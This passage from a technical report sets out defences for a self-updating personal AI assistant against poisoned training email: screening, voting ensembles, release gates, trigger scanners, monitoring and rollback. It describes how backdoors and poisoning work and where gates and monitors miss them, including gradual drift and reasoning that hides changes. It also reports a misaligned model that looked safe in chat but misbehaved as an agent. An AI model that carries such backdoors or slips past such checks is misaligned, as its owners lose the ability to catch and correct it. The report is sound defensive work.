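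The same method couldn't tell focused attack emails from ordinary spam. Almost any test set will reveal the damage from a dictionary attack, but the test messages probably don't contain the words that a focused attack targets. The developer could add invented messages about likely targets, but would have to guess what the attacker wants. The method also draws its samples from existing mail, which has to be mostly clean, so for an assistant the samples should come from the owner's tier.

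Using this procedure on a language model would take a lot of computation. Even if all 300 items shared the same five random draws, a night's screening would require 1,505 short training runs and 75,250 test answers. The runs would involve about 100 times as much training as one pass over the day's items. Testing each sender's items as a group would reduce the computation and make small effects easier to measure.

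A faster approach compares an item's gradient with that of a known bad response. If the two agree, this suggests that training on the item would make the response more likely. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) notes that methods for tracing training data are often too slow for large models, but that comparing gradients is more efficient. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compressed the gradients and calculated them for only the last four blocks of the network, processing 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. At that speed, one processor would need less than ten seconds for 300 items.

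Accuracy is therefore now a bigger obstacle than cost. Reddy and colleagues compared insecure code, which can make a model trained on it broadly hostile, with closely matched secure code. In one model the insecure example scored higher in 86.5 percent of random pairs, but in another the figure was only 60.4 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from chance. Removing the worst-scoring 20 percent of a large dataset made models up to 22 percent less vulnerable to an automated attack on their safety training. But losing a fifth of the data is a serious drawback for a personal assistant.

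Other results are mixed. In *IF-GUIDE* (2025), using a standard influence method to remove up to 10 percent of the data reduced a small model's toxicity by at most 10 percent. Gradient methods also did poorly in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), where 5 percent of 5,000 examples carried a backdoor and closely resembled the clean ones. A method based on the model's internal representations found nearly all the backdoored examples, but it needed a prompt that had already triggered the backdoor.

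All these methods need an example of the bad behaviour to compare against. A developer can list habits the assistant must never learn, such as approving invoices without checking them or sending files without asking, and score each new piece of data against that list. An attack that teaches a habit missing from the list may pass the screening.

### Partition and vote

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee and don't need to recognise poison at all. In the method of Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, a fixed rule assigns each training item to one of several groups, and software trains a separate model on each group. The models then vote on every answer. One added item changes one group, so it can change at most one vote. Leaving ties aside,

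poisoned items tolerated = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

Suppose 15 models vote on whether an invoice needs checking, with 11 voting yes and 4 voting no. Three poisoned items could not change the result, because even if each one switched a vote, yes would still win by 8 to 7. A fourth could reverse it.

Requiring an attacker to send four emails gives little protection against someone who writes every day. The developer could instead group items by sender, so that all of one stranger's emails, and anything a model wrote based on them, reach the same model. The guarantee would then cover three hostile senders, however many emails each sent. An attacker would need four addresses that fell into different groups, so verifying senders' identities would become important again.

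The price is that each model trains on less data. Levine and Feizi measured this on images:

| Training images | Models | Accuracy | Poisoned images tolerated for at least half the test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

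On the harder photographs, using more models weakened the guarantee because each model became so inaccurate that the votes were close. Splitting the example assistant's 300 nightly items among 15 adapters would leave each with 20, which may be too few to learn the owner's habits.

Wang and Feizi adapted the idea to data that arrives over time. They train one model on each period's data, and the latest models vote on the answer. An attack that began three periods ago can affect only three of the voting models, however many items the attacker sent. They tested this by sorting news headlines into 41 categories, with a new model every month and 24 models voting. For a sizeable share of the headlines, no attack that had started within the last 8 to 11 months could have changed the answer. The vote was about as accurate as a single model, which scored 54 percent.

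The example assistant could keep 14 adapters, each trained on one night's items, and combine their outputs by vote. Each adapter would have to start afresh instead of continuing from the previous night's, and replay would have to stop, because it carries old poison into new adapters. Even then, a stranger who wrote every night for two weeks would reach all 14.

Voting on free text is harder than voting on categories, because changing one word affects every word after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the guarantees to text and to an agent's use of tools. It distinguishes a guarantee that no word will change from a guarantee that a particular harmful output won't appear. An assistant mostly needs the second, which allows harmless rewording but can rule out a changed account number. Ghitu and Wicker certified some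 tool calls against changes to up to 0.5 percent of the training data, and in practical tests voting cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48 percent to below 6 percent. However, running many models for every word makes answers slow, so an assistant might reserve voting for decisions such as whether to make a payment or share a file.

### Clipping and noise

During training, the developer can also limit each item's influence by clipping, which shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed maximum length. Suppose 299 items have gradients of length 1 and a poisoned item has one of length 20. Without clipping, the poisoned item contributes 20/319 of the total length, or 6.3 percent. With a maximum of 1, it contributes 1/300, or 0.33 percent. An attacker can still send more items, but the developer can also clip the combined gradient of everything from one sender.

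Adding random noise to the clipped total gives a formal guarantee known as differential privacy, which researchers developed to protect people's data. As *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) defines it, adding or changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome only by a limited amount:

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

A smaller ε means a stricter limit and more noise, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The limit applies to any outcome, including a successful attack. With ε = 1 and negligible δ, one poisoned item could raise an attack's chance of success from 1 percent to at most 2.7 percent. The factors multiply across items, so ten items give a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which makes the guarantee worthless. Limiting the factor for ten items to 2.7 would require ε = 0.1 and correspondingly more noise.

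Noise already costs a lot of accuracy at ordinary settings. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* compares models trained with clipping alone and with clipping plus noise, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another:

| Model | Accuracy with clipping | With clipping and noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 80.7% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.3% | 73.8% |
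| VaultGemma-1B | 63.9% | 32.4% |

The test has three possible answers, so the last model did no better than guessing. The noise did block all 9,600 attempts to extract planted text, while clipping alone helped some models much more than others.

This method suits a personal adapter poorly. The noise has to be large enough to hide any single item, so it distorts a total over 300 items much more than a total over 300 million. An operator training one shared model on millions of users' data may find the distortion acceptable. For the example assistant, clipping each sender's combined gradient without adding noise is probably better, though it gives no formal guarantee.

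## Auditing each update before it goes live

Some poisoned items will get past any screening, so a developer also needs to test what the model has learned from them. A release gate is software that compares each newly trained version with an older one the developer trusts, and puts the new version into use only if it passes. For the example assistant, the gate would run every night after training. If the new adapter failed, the assistant would keep using the old one.

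Whether the gate catches a gradual attack can depend on which older version it compares each update with. Suppose an attack lowers the share of suspicious links that the assistant warns about by one percentage point a night, and the gate can't detect changes smaller than three points. If the gate compares each version with the previous night's, it will pass all of them, and after 14 nights the share will be 14 points lower. A comparison with a fixed trusted version would probably reveal the drop within the first week. But the assistant is supposed to learn, so someone has to review the accumulated changes from time to time and approve a new trusted version.

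A reasonable gate would combine five checks:

| Check | What the gate compares | What could get past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour tests | Answers to a fixed set of questions about the assistant's general habits | A change of a few percentage points |
| Safety tests | Refusals, and how probable the model finds harmful answers | Compliance that needs a trigger |
| Profitable topics | Answers about payments, approvals, links and products | A topic that nobody thought to test |
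| Reference drift | Next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts | A change confined to a narrow situation |
| Weight change | The size and direction of the change in the adapter | A small change hidden among honest ones |

### How small a change behaviour tests can detect

A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the developer first has to know how much the test results vary when the model hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured this for two open models with eight and nine billion weights. One set of tests had 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would turn down money, access or powers that its task didn't require. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. A developer who blocked every update after a 3-point drop would therefore block many harmless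 ones.

Kaplan calculates the smallest change that a test will detect 80 percent of the time as

minimum detectable change = 2.8 × standard error

where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference. With 30 questions, this came to about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the right answer, and to between 6.5 and 11 points for models that varied more. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so lowering the limit from 8 points to 2 would take 16 times as many, or 480. Extra wordings of the same question help less, because a model tends to answer them alike. A better judge model wouldn't help much either, since the judge caused only 2 to 16 percent of the variability.

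The gate should score each kind of behaviour separately. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds didn't change, although two of them had clearly got worse. But separate scores produce more false alarms. If the gate tests 20 kinds of behaviour, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, at least one will fail on 64 percent of nights when nothing is wrong. The developer could retest any failed category with new questions and stop the update only if it fails again. That would reduce false alarms to about 5 percent of nights, but the gate would miss more real changes, because a change has to show up twice.

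Kaplan's most important result for a release gate concerns models that reason before they answer. He trained adapters for Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. He then tested the same adapters with reasoning switched on and off, and compared them with one trained only on correct answers:

| Harmful share of the training data | Fall in the self-interest score, reasoning on | Reasoning off | Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | Reasoning off |
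| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, a gate would have passed the adapter trained on 75 percent harmful answers, because a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. An assistant might switch reasoning off to save time or battery power, and the harmful behaviour would then appear. The gate should therefore run its tests in every mode the assistant uses.

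The audit should also test the assistant while it uses tools. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which further safety training made a misaligned model look fine in chat tests, but the model kept misbehaving in tasks where it acted as an agent.

### Refusals that weaken without an attack

An update can fail a safety test even when nobody has poisoned the training data. After Kaplan trained Qwen on correct medical advice, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87 to 79 percent. The test used only 35 requests, so the drop could be due to chance, but Kaplan cites earlier work that found the same effect. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that even brief training on a plain prompt can weaken refusals in smaller models. A failed safety test is therefore weak evidence of an attack, but still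 a good reason to hold the update back.

Antonelli and colleagues propose a check that can raise an alarm before the model writes anything harmful. The operator keeps a private set of harmful requests, each paired with the opening of an answer that complies. After training, software measures the model's perplexity on these openings and compares it with the perplexity before training. A fall means the model now assigns these openings a higher probability, and the software raises an alarm if the fall exceeds a set amount.

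As in the decay test, probabilities can change long before the replies do. Suppose an update lowers the average loss on the openings from 3.0 to 2.5 per token, which reduces the perplexity from about 20 to 12. A ten-token opening then becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as probable. If its probability was one in ten trillion, it is now about one in 70 billion, which is still far too low for the opening to appear in an ordinary test.

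In Antonelli and colleagues' tests against their own basic attacks, the detector caught most manipulation and raised few false alarms. They built it for services that train briefly on each request, but the same comparison would work for a nightly adapter. They warn that it is unlikely to hold up against attackers who adapt to it. A backdoor could evade it, since the private set would probably lack the trigger.

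### Questions about what an attacker could gain

General tests are a poor way to find an attack on one narrow subject. PoisonForge's average rates for the planted item are 39 percent on the targeted task and 0.5 percent on others. At those rates, 300 general questions would produce the item once or twice, which a reviewer could easily overlook, while 50 targeted questions would produce it about 19 times.

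For the example assistant, the subjects an attacker could profit from include suppliers' account numbers, which invoices need approval, which links are safe, whom to send files to, and which hotels or products to recommend. The gate can check some answers against records that the assistant doesn't train on, such as account numbers in the owner's accounting software. Recommendations have no correct answer, but a sudden preference for one hotel is easy to see when the trusted version named several.

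Unlike someone who downloads a finished model, the operator of a weight-updating assistant has the training data. Software can list the names, companies and products in the night's 300 items and ask both the old and updated versions about each. This would cover even a supplier the developer has never heard of. Fixed templates are safer than a language model for writing these questions, since an email could contain instructions aimed at the model.

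### Drift on a reference set

A reference set is a fixed collection of ordinary prompts that the model never trains on. Instead of marking the answers, software measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

drift on one prompt = Σ new(v) × log [ new(v) / old(v) ]

Here new(v) and old(v) are the probabilities that the two versions give to the next token v, and the sum runs over all tokens. The gate averages this sum over the reference set. A drift of zero means the probabilities haven't changed. A drift of 3 means the tokens the new version tends to choose have become about e³, or 20, times as probable as before.

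Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, trained one adapter on three tasks in turn, with 500 examples each. The tasks were classifying central bank statements, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems. They used three models with at most about one billion weights and no replay:

| Model | Gain on the first task | Drift after the first task | Drift after all three | Final average accuracy |
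| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | 33 points | 3.0 | 8.0 | 32.0% |
| Qwen | 28 points | 0.5 | 3.3 | 59.1% |
| Llama | 28 points | 0.5 | 3.8 | 48.5% |

Gemma did best of the three models on the first task, but it had already drifted about six times as far as the others. During the second task, its score on that task rose slightly, while its score on the first fell by about 24 points. A gate that tested only the newest task would have missed this drop.

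Drift was less useful as a fixed threshold. Qwen ended with a drift of 3.3, more than Gemma's after one task, and was still the most accurate model. Across both task orders Paula and colleagues tried, more drift went with lower accuracy (correlation −0.68). But the correlation was −0.85 in one order and only −0.29 in the other, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with nine measurements. They say the measure needs more validation before anyone uses it to decide when to intervene. They didn't test any attacks.

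A narrow attack would barely affect the average drift. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns the attacked supplier and its drift is 3, it adds only 0.003 to the average. The gate should therefore also list the prompts with the largest drift so that someone can review them.

### The size and direction of the weight change

The gate can also examine the weights. For a LoRA adapter, it should compare the product BA before and after the update, because different pairs of matrices B and A can give the same product. It can then measure the length of the change and the angle between it and the changes from earlier nights.

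Measuring the length and direction of each night's weight change would catch an update that went badly wrong, for instance because someone had raised the learning rate, but a small attack is much harder to detect. Suppose an ordinary night's change has length 10, and the poison adds a change of length 1 at right angles to it. The total length is then √101, or about 10.05, and the direction turns by less than six degrees. Ordinary day-to-day differences in the mail the assistant trains on would probably hide a shift that small.

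The nearest published test is by Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*. They trained image classifiers on a series of tasks and gave the attacker control of one whole task. The attacker corrupted the images, for example by blurring them, in all or half of that task's classes. This made the classifiers worse at other tasks too, mainly the earlier ones.

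The defence by Pawlak and colleagues saves the model before each task, tests it afterwards and restores the saved copy if it fails. They describe the test in terms of weight changes, but their algorithm measures activations, the numbers that each layer computes from an input. It averages the activations at every layer before and after training, then adds up the differences from one layer to the next. The model fails if the total climbs faster than it did for an early task known to be clean.

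The test caught 80 percent of the attacks on all classes and 60 percent of the attacks on half of them. Its overall accuracy was 92.3 percent in the first case and 86.2 percent in the second, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 92 percent, because 92 percent of the tasks were clean. These figures imply false alarms on about 7 and 12 percent of the clean tasks, so only about half of the alarms were real in the first case and a third in the second.

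The attack was also much cruder than planting a few emails. Corrupting 80 percent of the images in half the classes did far less damage than corrupting all of them, so the attacker needed to corrupt a large part of the task's data. A stranger who supplies one item in 300 would change the activations much less. But the poisoned classifiers scored reasonably well on validation images from the same poisoned task and much worse on clean ones, so the gate's test questions also shouldn't come from the data it is checking.

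### Searching for an unknown trigger

A backdoor can pass all these tests if none of them contains its trigger, so some researchers try to recover the trigger from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue 510 times with different sampling settings. Backdoored models often recite their poisoned training examples.
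2. Find the strings that recur most often in these continuations.
3. Put each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and measure three signs of a trigger: the model pays little attention to the string while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its normal one.
4. Rank the candidates by these signs.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. The scanner did less well on backdoors that made models write insecure code, where the output varies. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence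 "rather than a silver bullet".

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that some entirely different words also worked. But how closely the input must match the trigger varies between models, and Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that a similar phrase usually didn't set off.

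It is unclear how well the first step would work on a nightly adapter. A model that has seen a poisoned email only once or twice may not have memorised it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak signs of memorisation even in a thoroughly trained backdoor. The example assistant's developer could skip that step and take candidate strings from the stored training items, starting with phrases that recur in one sender's emails.

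Haselhorst and colleagues use a different method that can find triggers that depend on meaning. They train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's normal workings but not its hidden behaviour, because the trigger is missing from those prompts. They then look for other prompts on which the two models' activations differ. One of their backdoors was set off when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter didn't set it off, but the two models' activations differed on them by six standard deviations more than on typical prompts, which would give an auditor a strong hint.

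The method isn't expected to locate an arbitrary string, because no related prompts would reveal it. Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection, and its success rate fell from 100 percent to between 13 and 48 percent. They tested this on only that backdoor, and all their suspect models had seven to nine billion weights. The check uses 10,000 prompts, which is as many items as the example assistant takes in over a month, so it suits a monthly review better than a nightly gate.

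An auditor who already knows the planted behaviour may still fail to find the situation that triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with knowledge of the behaviour and tried to identify the trigger, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### What a clean test result can prove

If a planted behaviour appears in 1 percent of replies to a certain kind of question, the chance that 300 independent questions of that kind all miss it is

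0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percent. For a behaviour that appears in 0.1 percent of replies, the same confidence would take about 3,000 questions. Asking the same 300 every night adds little, since a model that gave a harmless answer yesterday will probably give it again. The gate therefore needs a fixed set, so that results are comparable, and a second set that changes every night.

A backdoored model may never misbehave without the trigger, in which case no number of ordinary questions will reveal the backdoor. Guessing the trigger is also impractical. A trigger of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has a trillion possibilities, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 32 years. The search can be much shorter if the backdoor also responds to phrases close to the trigger, but the developer can't count on that.

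Auditing also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that nobody else can detect. The paper's first construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model gives the attacker's chosen output if its input carries a valid signature, and otherwise behaves like the original. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find a triggering input by testing the model.

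One kind of backdoor activates when an input carries a valid signature, and an auditor who can read the weights might notice the code that checks for it. A second kind has been proven undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data. But the proof covers only certain methods that learn from randomly generated features, which are much simpler than a language model, and the attacker has to tamper with the random numbers used to generate those features.

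In both constructions, the attacker carries out the training or controls its randomness. A stranger who can only send emails does neither, so the proofs don't show that poisoned emails could plant such a backdoor. They matter more to a developer who pays another company to train the base model, because no audit of the finished model can guarantee that it has no backdoor.

### Watching the model in use

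A backdoor that stays hidden during testing must become active when someone uses the trigger, so a detector can keep monitoring the model's activations after release. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, also presents a mathematical proof as support for continuous monitoring of AI systems. Cui and colleagues tested an activation detector called BadActs on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using the backdoor that had survived every round of clean training. BadActs caught 99 percent of the inputs that contained the trigger, but it also flagged 10 percent of clean inputs.

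If the example assistant ran this detector on 300 inputs a day, it would raise about 30 false alarms. Even if one input every day contained a trigger, only about 3 percent of the alarms would be real. The owner couldn't review that many, but the assistant could ask her to confirm only when an input that raised an alarm was about to make it pay someone or send a file. Few inputs lead to such actions, so it would interrupt her far less often.

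Detecting a trigger doesn't necessarily give the developer a way to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that made a model switch languages, and found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Turning off many of these features rarely stopped the switch. Features elsewhere in the network did control it, so to block the behaviour, a developer has to test which features control it.

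### Who audits a private adapter

A company with one shared model can employ people to read test results and investigate odd answers. But the example assistant's adapter was trained on its owner's private mail, and she may not want anyone else to query it. Company staff who tested the adapter could extract some of that mail. Microsoft's scanner, for instance, works by getting the model to recite its training data.

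The gate could instead run on the owner's device, or on a server the company's staff can't access, and report only whether each check passed. The behaviour tests and the reference set contain nothing personal, so the company can supply them. The questions about suppliers and payments have to come from the owner's data and should be kept with that data. An outside auditor could examine the gate's software and run it on deliberately poisoned test adapters without seeing any owner's real adapter.

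Running the audit on the owner's device makes it harder to keep the test questions, a set of harmful requests, secret. An attacker can buy the same assistant, copy the questions and practise until an attack passes. A sealed server protects the questions better, but the owner then has to trust whoever runs it.

Only the owner can judge many of the flagged answers, because she knows such things as whether she changed suppliers. She can't be expected to interpret a KL divergence of 3, so the gate should show her a concrete difference, such as "yesterday's version asked before paying this company, and the new one doesn't", along with the items that mention the company.

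The company could detect widespread problems by totaling users' test results, without reading any adapter. If 1 percent of a million adapters normally fail the payment test and 3 percent fail one night, about 20,000 more users than usual have the problem. The cause could be a mass mailing or a mistake in the company's own software. An attack on a single person wouldn't show up in these totals, so that person's own gate would have to catch it.

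## Rolling back and repairing a poisoned model

An attack can pass every check in the release gate and be discovered only when the assistant does something wrong. Suppose the example assistant has been in use for a year. On day 10, counting from the start of a new month, a stranger's first poisoned email enters the nightly update, and another follows every day. On day 31 the owner notices that the assistant has been passing one supplier's invoices without the check it used to require. By then 21 poisoned emails have entered training, and all 14 saved versions were made after the first poisoned email entered.

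### The order of the work

The operator should respond in roughly this order:

1. Stop the nightly updates, and also stop the automatic deletion of old versions, data and logs.
2. Copy the logs, replay data, stored notes and saved versions to a place the assistant can't write to.
3. Switch to a version from before the attack, or to the base model without its adapter.
4. Find out when the poison entered, who sent it and by what route.
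5. Remove it from the replay data, the stored notes and any training examples that a model wrote from it, and close the route.
6. Rebuild the adapter from a clean version.
7. Test it on the request that exposed the attack, on rewordings of that request and on the usual gate questions. Then restart the updates and repeat these tests for several weeks.

Automatic deletion is easy to forget, and it destroys another old version every night. Switching versions should take minutes if someone has practised it, not the day that OpenAI needed for GPT-4o. Until the switch is complete, the software can require the owner's confirmation for every payment and shared file. Someone also has to check what the assistant did between day 10 and day 31, since restoring old weights doesn't recover money already sent to a fraudster.

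The assistant's own writing from those three weeks is as suspect as the stranger's emails. The assistant may already have been poisoned when it wrote question-and-answer pairs from honest documents, and training on a model's output can pass on traits that a reader can't see in the text. The safest course is to discard everything the assistant wrote after day 9 and have a clean model write new examples from the original documents.

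### Keeping versions that are old enough

The saved versions available on day 31 come from nights 17 to 30. The last clean one, from night 9, was deleted on night 23, eight days before the discovery. The base model is still clean, but the owner would lose more than a year of the model's learning by going back to it.

Weekly and monthly versions avoid this. The table also shows what would happen if nobody noticed the attack until day 100.

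| Versions kept | Newest clean version on day 31 | Nights of learning lost | Newest clean version on day 100 | Nights of learning lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 nightly | None | 395 | None | 464 |
| 14 nightly, 8 weekly | Night 7 | 23 | None | 464 |
| 14 nightly, 8 weekly, 13 monthly | Night 7 | 23 | Night 0 | 99 |

A series of saved versions is sure to include a clean one if

interval × (versions kept − 1) ≥ days from the first poisoned item to its discovery

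Fourteen nightly versions cover 13 days, eight weekly ones cover 49, and thirteen monthly ones cover 360. This attack took 21 days to find, longer than the nightly versions cover. An adapter takes little storage. One with 70 million weights takes about 140 megabytes at two bytes per weight, so all 35 versions would fit in five gigabytes.

The operator should plan for the slowest plausible detection, because a plan based on the average would miss the attacks that take longest to find. If a supplier sends an invoice every quarter, the assistant may have no occasion to misbehave for 90 days, and an attack on annual renewals could stay hidden for a year. The oldest saved version has to be older than the longest expected detection delay, because the first poisoned item an investigator finds may not have been the first to arrive.

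Going back to night 7 discards what the assistant learned from 6,900 items. The owner will see old mistakes return, and some of them matter for safety. If she told the assistant on day 20 never to send files to a former colleague, the restored version lacks that correction. The operator should list her corrections since night 7 and enforce the important ones in software until the rebuild is finished.

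### Tracing the responsible items

Before looking for poison in the weights, the operator should repeat the request that produced the bad response, without the stored notes and documents from its context. If the assistant now asks for the invoice check, the cause is probably a prompt injection or a malicious note, and the weights may be fine.

Saved versions of the model can help date an attack on its weights. Software asks each version the same invoice question and records the probability of the answer "no check needed". If the probability is 2 percent on night 7, 9 percent on night 14 and 40 percent on night 21, the poison probably began to arrive between days 8 and 14. Investigators can then search the provenance records for items since day 8 that mention the supplier, and might find 40 from six senders.

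Because an adapter takes little compute to train, the operator can test these senders by retraining from night 7 six times, leaving out a different sender each time, and checking whether the bad answer disappears. If two senders each supplied enough poison alone, the bad answer would remain when either one was left out. The operator should therefore also retrain with each sender's items included and the other five senders' items left out.

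*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) automated this kind of search for cases where nobody knows which items to suspect. The tool starts with one wrong answer and all the training data. For each item, it calculates a gradient that indicates the item's effect on the model's last layer, then sorts the items into two clusters by gradient. It briefly trains the model to forget one cluster. If the model remains at least as confident in the wrong answer, the tool treats that cluster as innocent, sets it aside and splits the rest. In one test, the loss on the wrong answer was 0.09 at first, 0.02 after the model forgot an innocent cluster and 6.91 after it forgot the poisoned one.

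Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4 percent of the items the tool flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8 percent of the poison. It took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. Influence functions, which estimate each item's effect separately, scored below 69 percent on both measures for a small image dataset and had not finished on a large one after 15 days on four processors. Shan and colleagues explain that poisoned items work as a group, so the effect of any single one is small and hard to measure.

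The models in these tests classified images or malware, and in the backdoor attacks on images a tenth of the training data was poisoned. One poisoned email in 300 would be harder to isolate. Newer work extends tracing to other settings. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) look for the participants who poisoned a shared model. The method in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* works on language models, but it needs a prompt that has already triggered the backdoor. An investigator on day 31 has one, because the owner saw the request that went wrong.

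None of these methods works unless the operator kept the right records before the attack:

- the exact text of every training example, with its provenance;
- the new and replayed items in each update, their order, the training settings and the random seed;
- for each answer the assistant gave, the version that produced it and everything in its context.

Without the order, the operator can't reproduce an update exactly.

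An attacker might also try to mislead the investigation. Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks that make the tool blame an innocent supplier of data, and they want a person to confirm its findings. Accusing someone requires few false positives, but an operator can leave emails out of the rebuild on weaker evidence, because losing an innocent one does almost no harm. An operator in doubt could drop every item from days 8 to 30 that might contain a stranger's text. That would remove about 2,800 of the 6,900 items and keep everything from the owner, her colleagues and her known contacts.

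### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Time for a personal adapter | What it removes | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restore an old version | Minutes | Everything learned since | No version is old enough |
| Discard the adapter | Minutes | Everything the adapter learned | The base model is poisoned too |
| Retrain from a clean version without the suspect items | Hours | The effect of those items | Poison that nobody identified goes back in |
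| Retrain one partition | Less than an hour to hours | The effect of the suspect items in that partition | The same, and each partition learns from less data |
| Continue training on clean data | Minutes to hours | Some kinds of general damage | Targeted behaviours often remain |
| Approximate unlearning | Minutes to hours | Hard to predict | The behaviour remains or returns, or the model gets worse |

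For the example assistant, the best plan is to restore the weights from night 7 immediately, then retrain on the remaining items from days 8 to 30. If each nightly update takes 20 minutes, all 23 take under eight hours. Full retraining may be too expensive for an operator with one large shared model, so researchers have looked for cheaper repairs.

The best-known design for reducing the computation needed for retraining is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues introduced in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). Like the partition-and-vote defence, it trains a separate model on each part, or shard, of the data. To remove an item, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it. *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (cleverhans, 2020) gives an example in which removing one item from a million means retraining on 99,999 items with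 ten shards, instead of 999,999. The operator also divides each shard into slices, trains the model on them in turn, and saves the model before each one. Retraining can then start from the version saved just before the slice with the unwanted item. The example assistant's nightly versions already work like slices.

Bourtoule and colleagues split shopping data into 20 shards of 50 slices each. They could then remove eight items from the model 4.63 times as fast as by full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a harder image dataset, removing 39 items was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about two points, which is encouraging for adapters because they also build on a trained model. The researchers designed their method, SISA, for privacy requests and left poisoning out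 of scope, because SISA's guarantee is stricter than a repair needs.

The savings also depend on how the operator divides the data. The stranger's 21 emails would have reached about 13 of 20 shards on average if software had assigned them at random, but only one if it had assigned them by sender. More shards reduce the retraining needed for each repair, but as *SoK* (2026) points out, the operator then has more models to train and maintain. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) judges SISA impractical for large language models because of its cost. It also finds that a version that partitions only the adapters generalises poorly and uses a lot of memory.

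In *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) avoid immediate retraining by giving each slice of data its own layers of a LoRA adapter. They train the last layer's adapter on slice 1, the next on slices 1 and 2, and so on, freezing each after training. If slice 2 turns out to be poisoned, the operator switches off its adapter layers and all those trained later. With one slice per week, this would return the example assistant to its state on night 7 without a saved copy.

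Their system also trains copies of the model on the slices in different orders. A copy trained in the order 3, 4, 1, 2 would lose only its final stage if slice 2 were bad. An assistant gets its data week by week, so it can't train out of order as the data arrives, but it could build such copies at the end of each month.

All these methods remove only the items that someone has identified. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers had manipulated 1 percent of the training data, and retraining failed to remove the damage even when the defender knew 80 percent of the manipulated items. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the new model learns the same trigger from the poison left in the data. If the operator finds 17 of the stranger's 21 emails, the rebuilt adapter is trained on the other four again, and replay may repeat them. This is another reason to exclude too much data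 rather than too little.

### Why unlearning is a poor substitute

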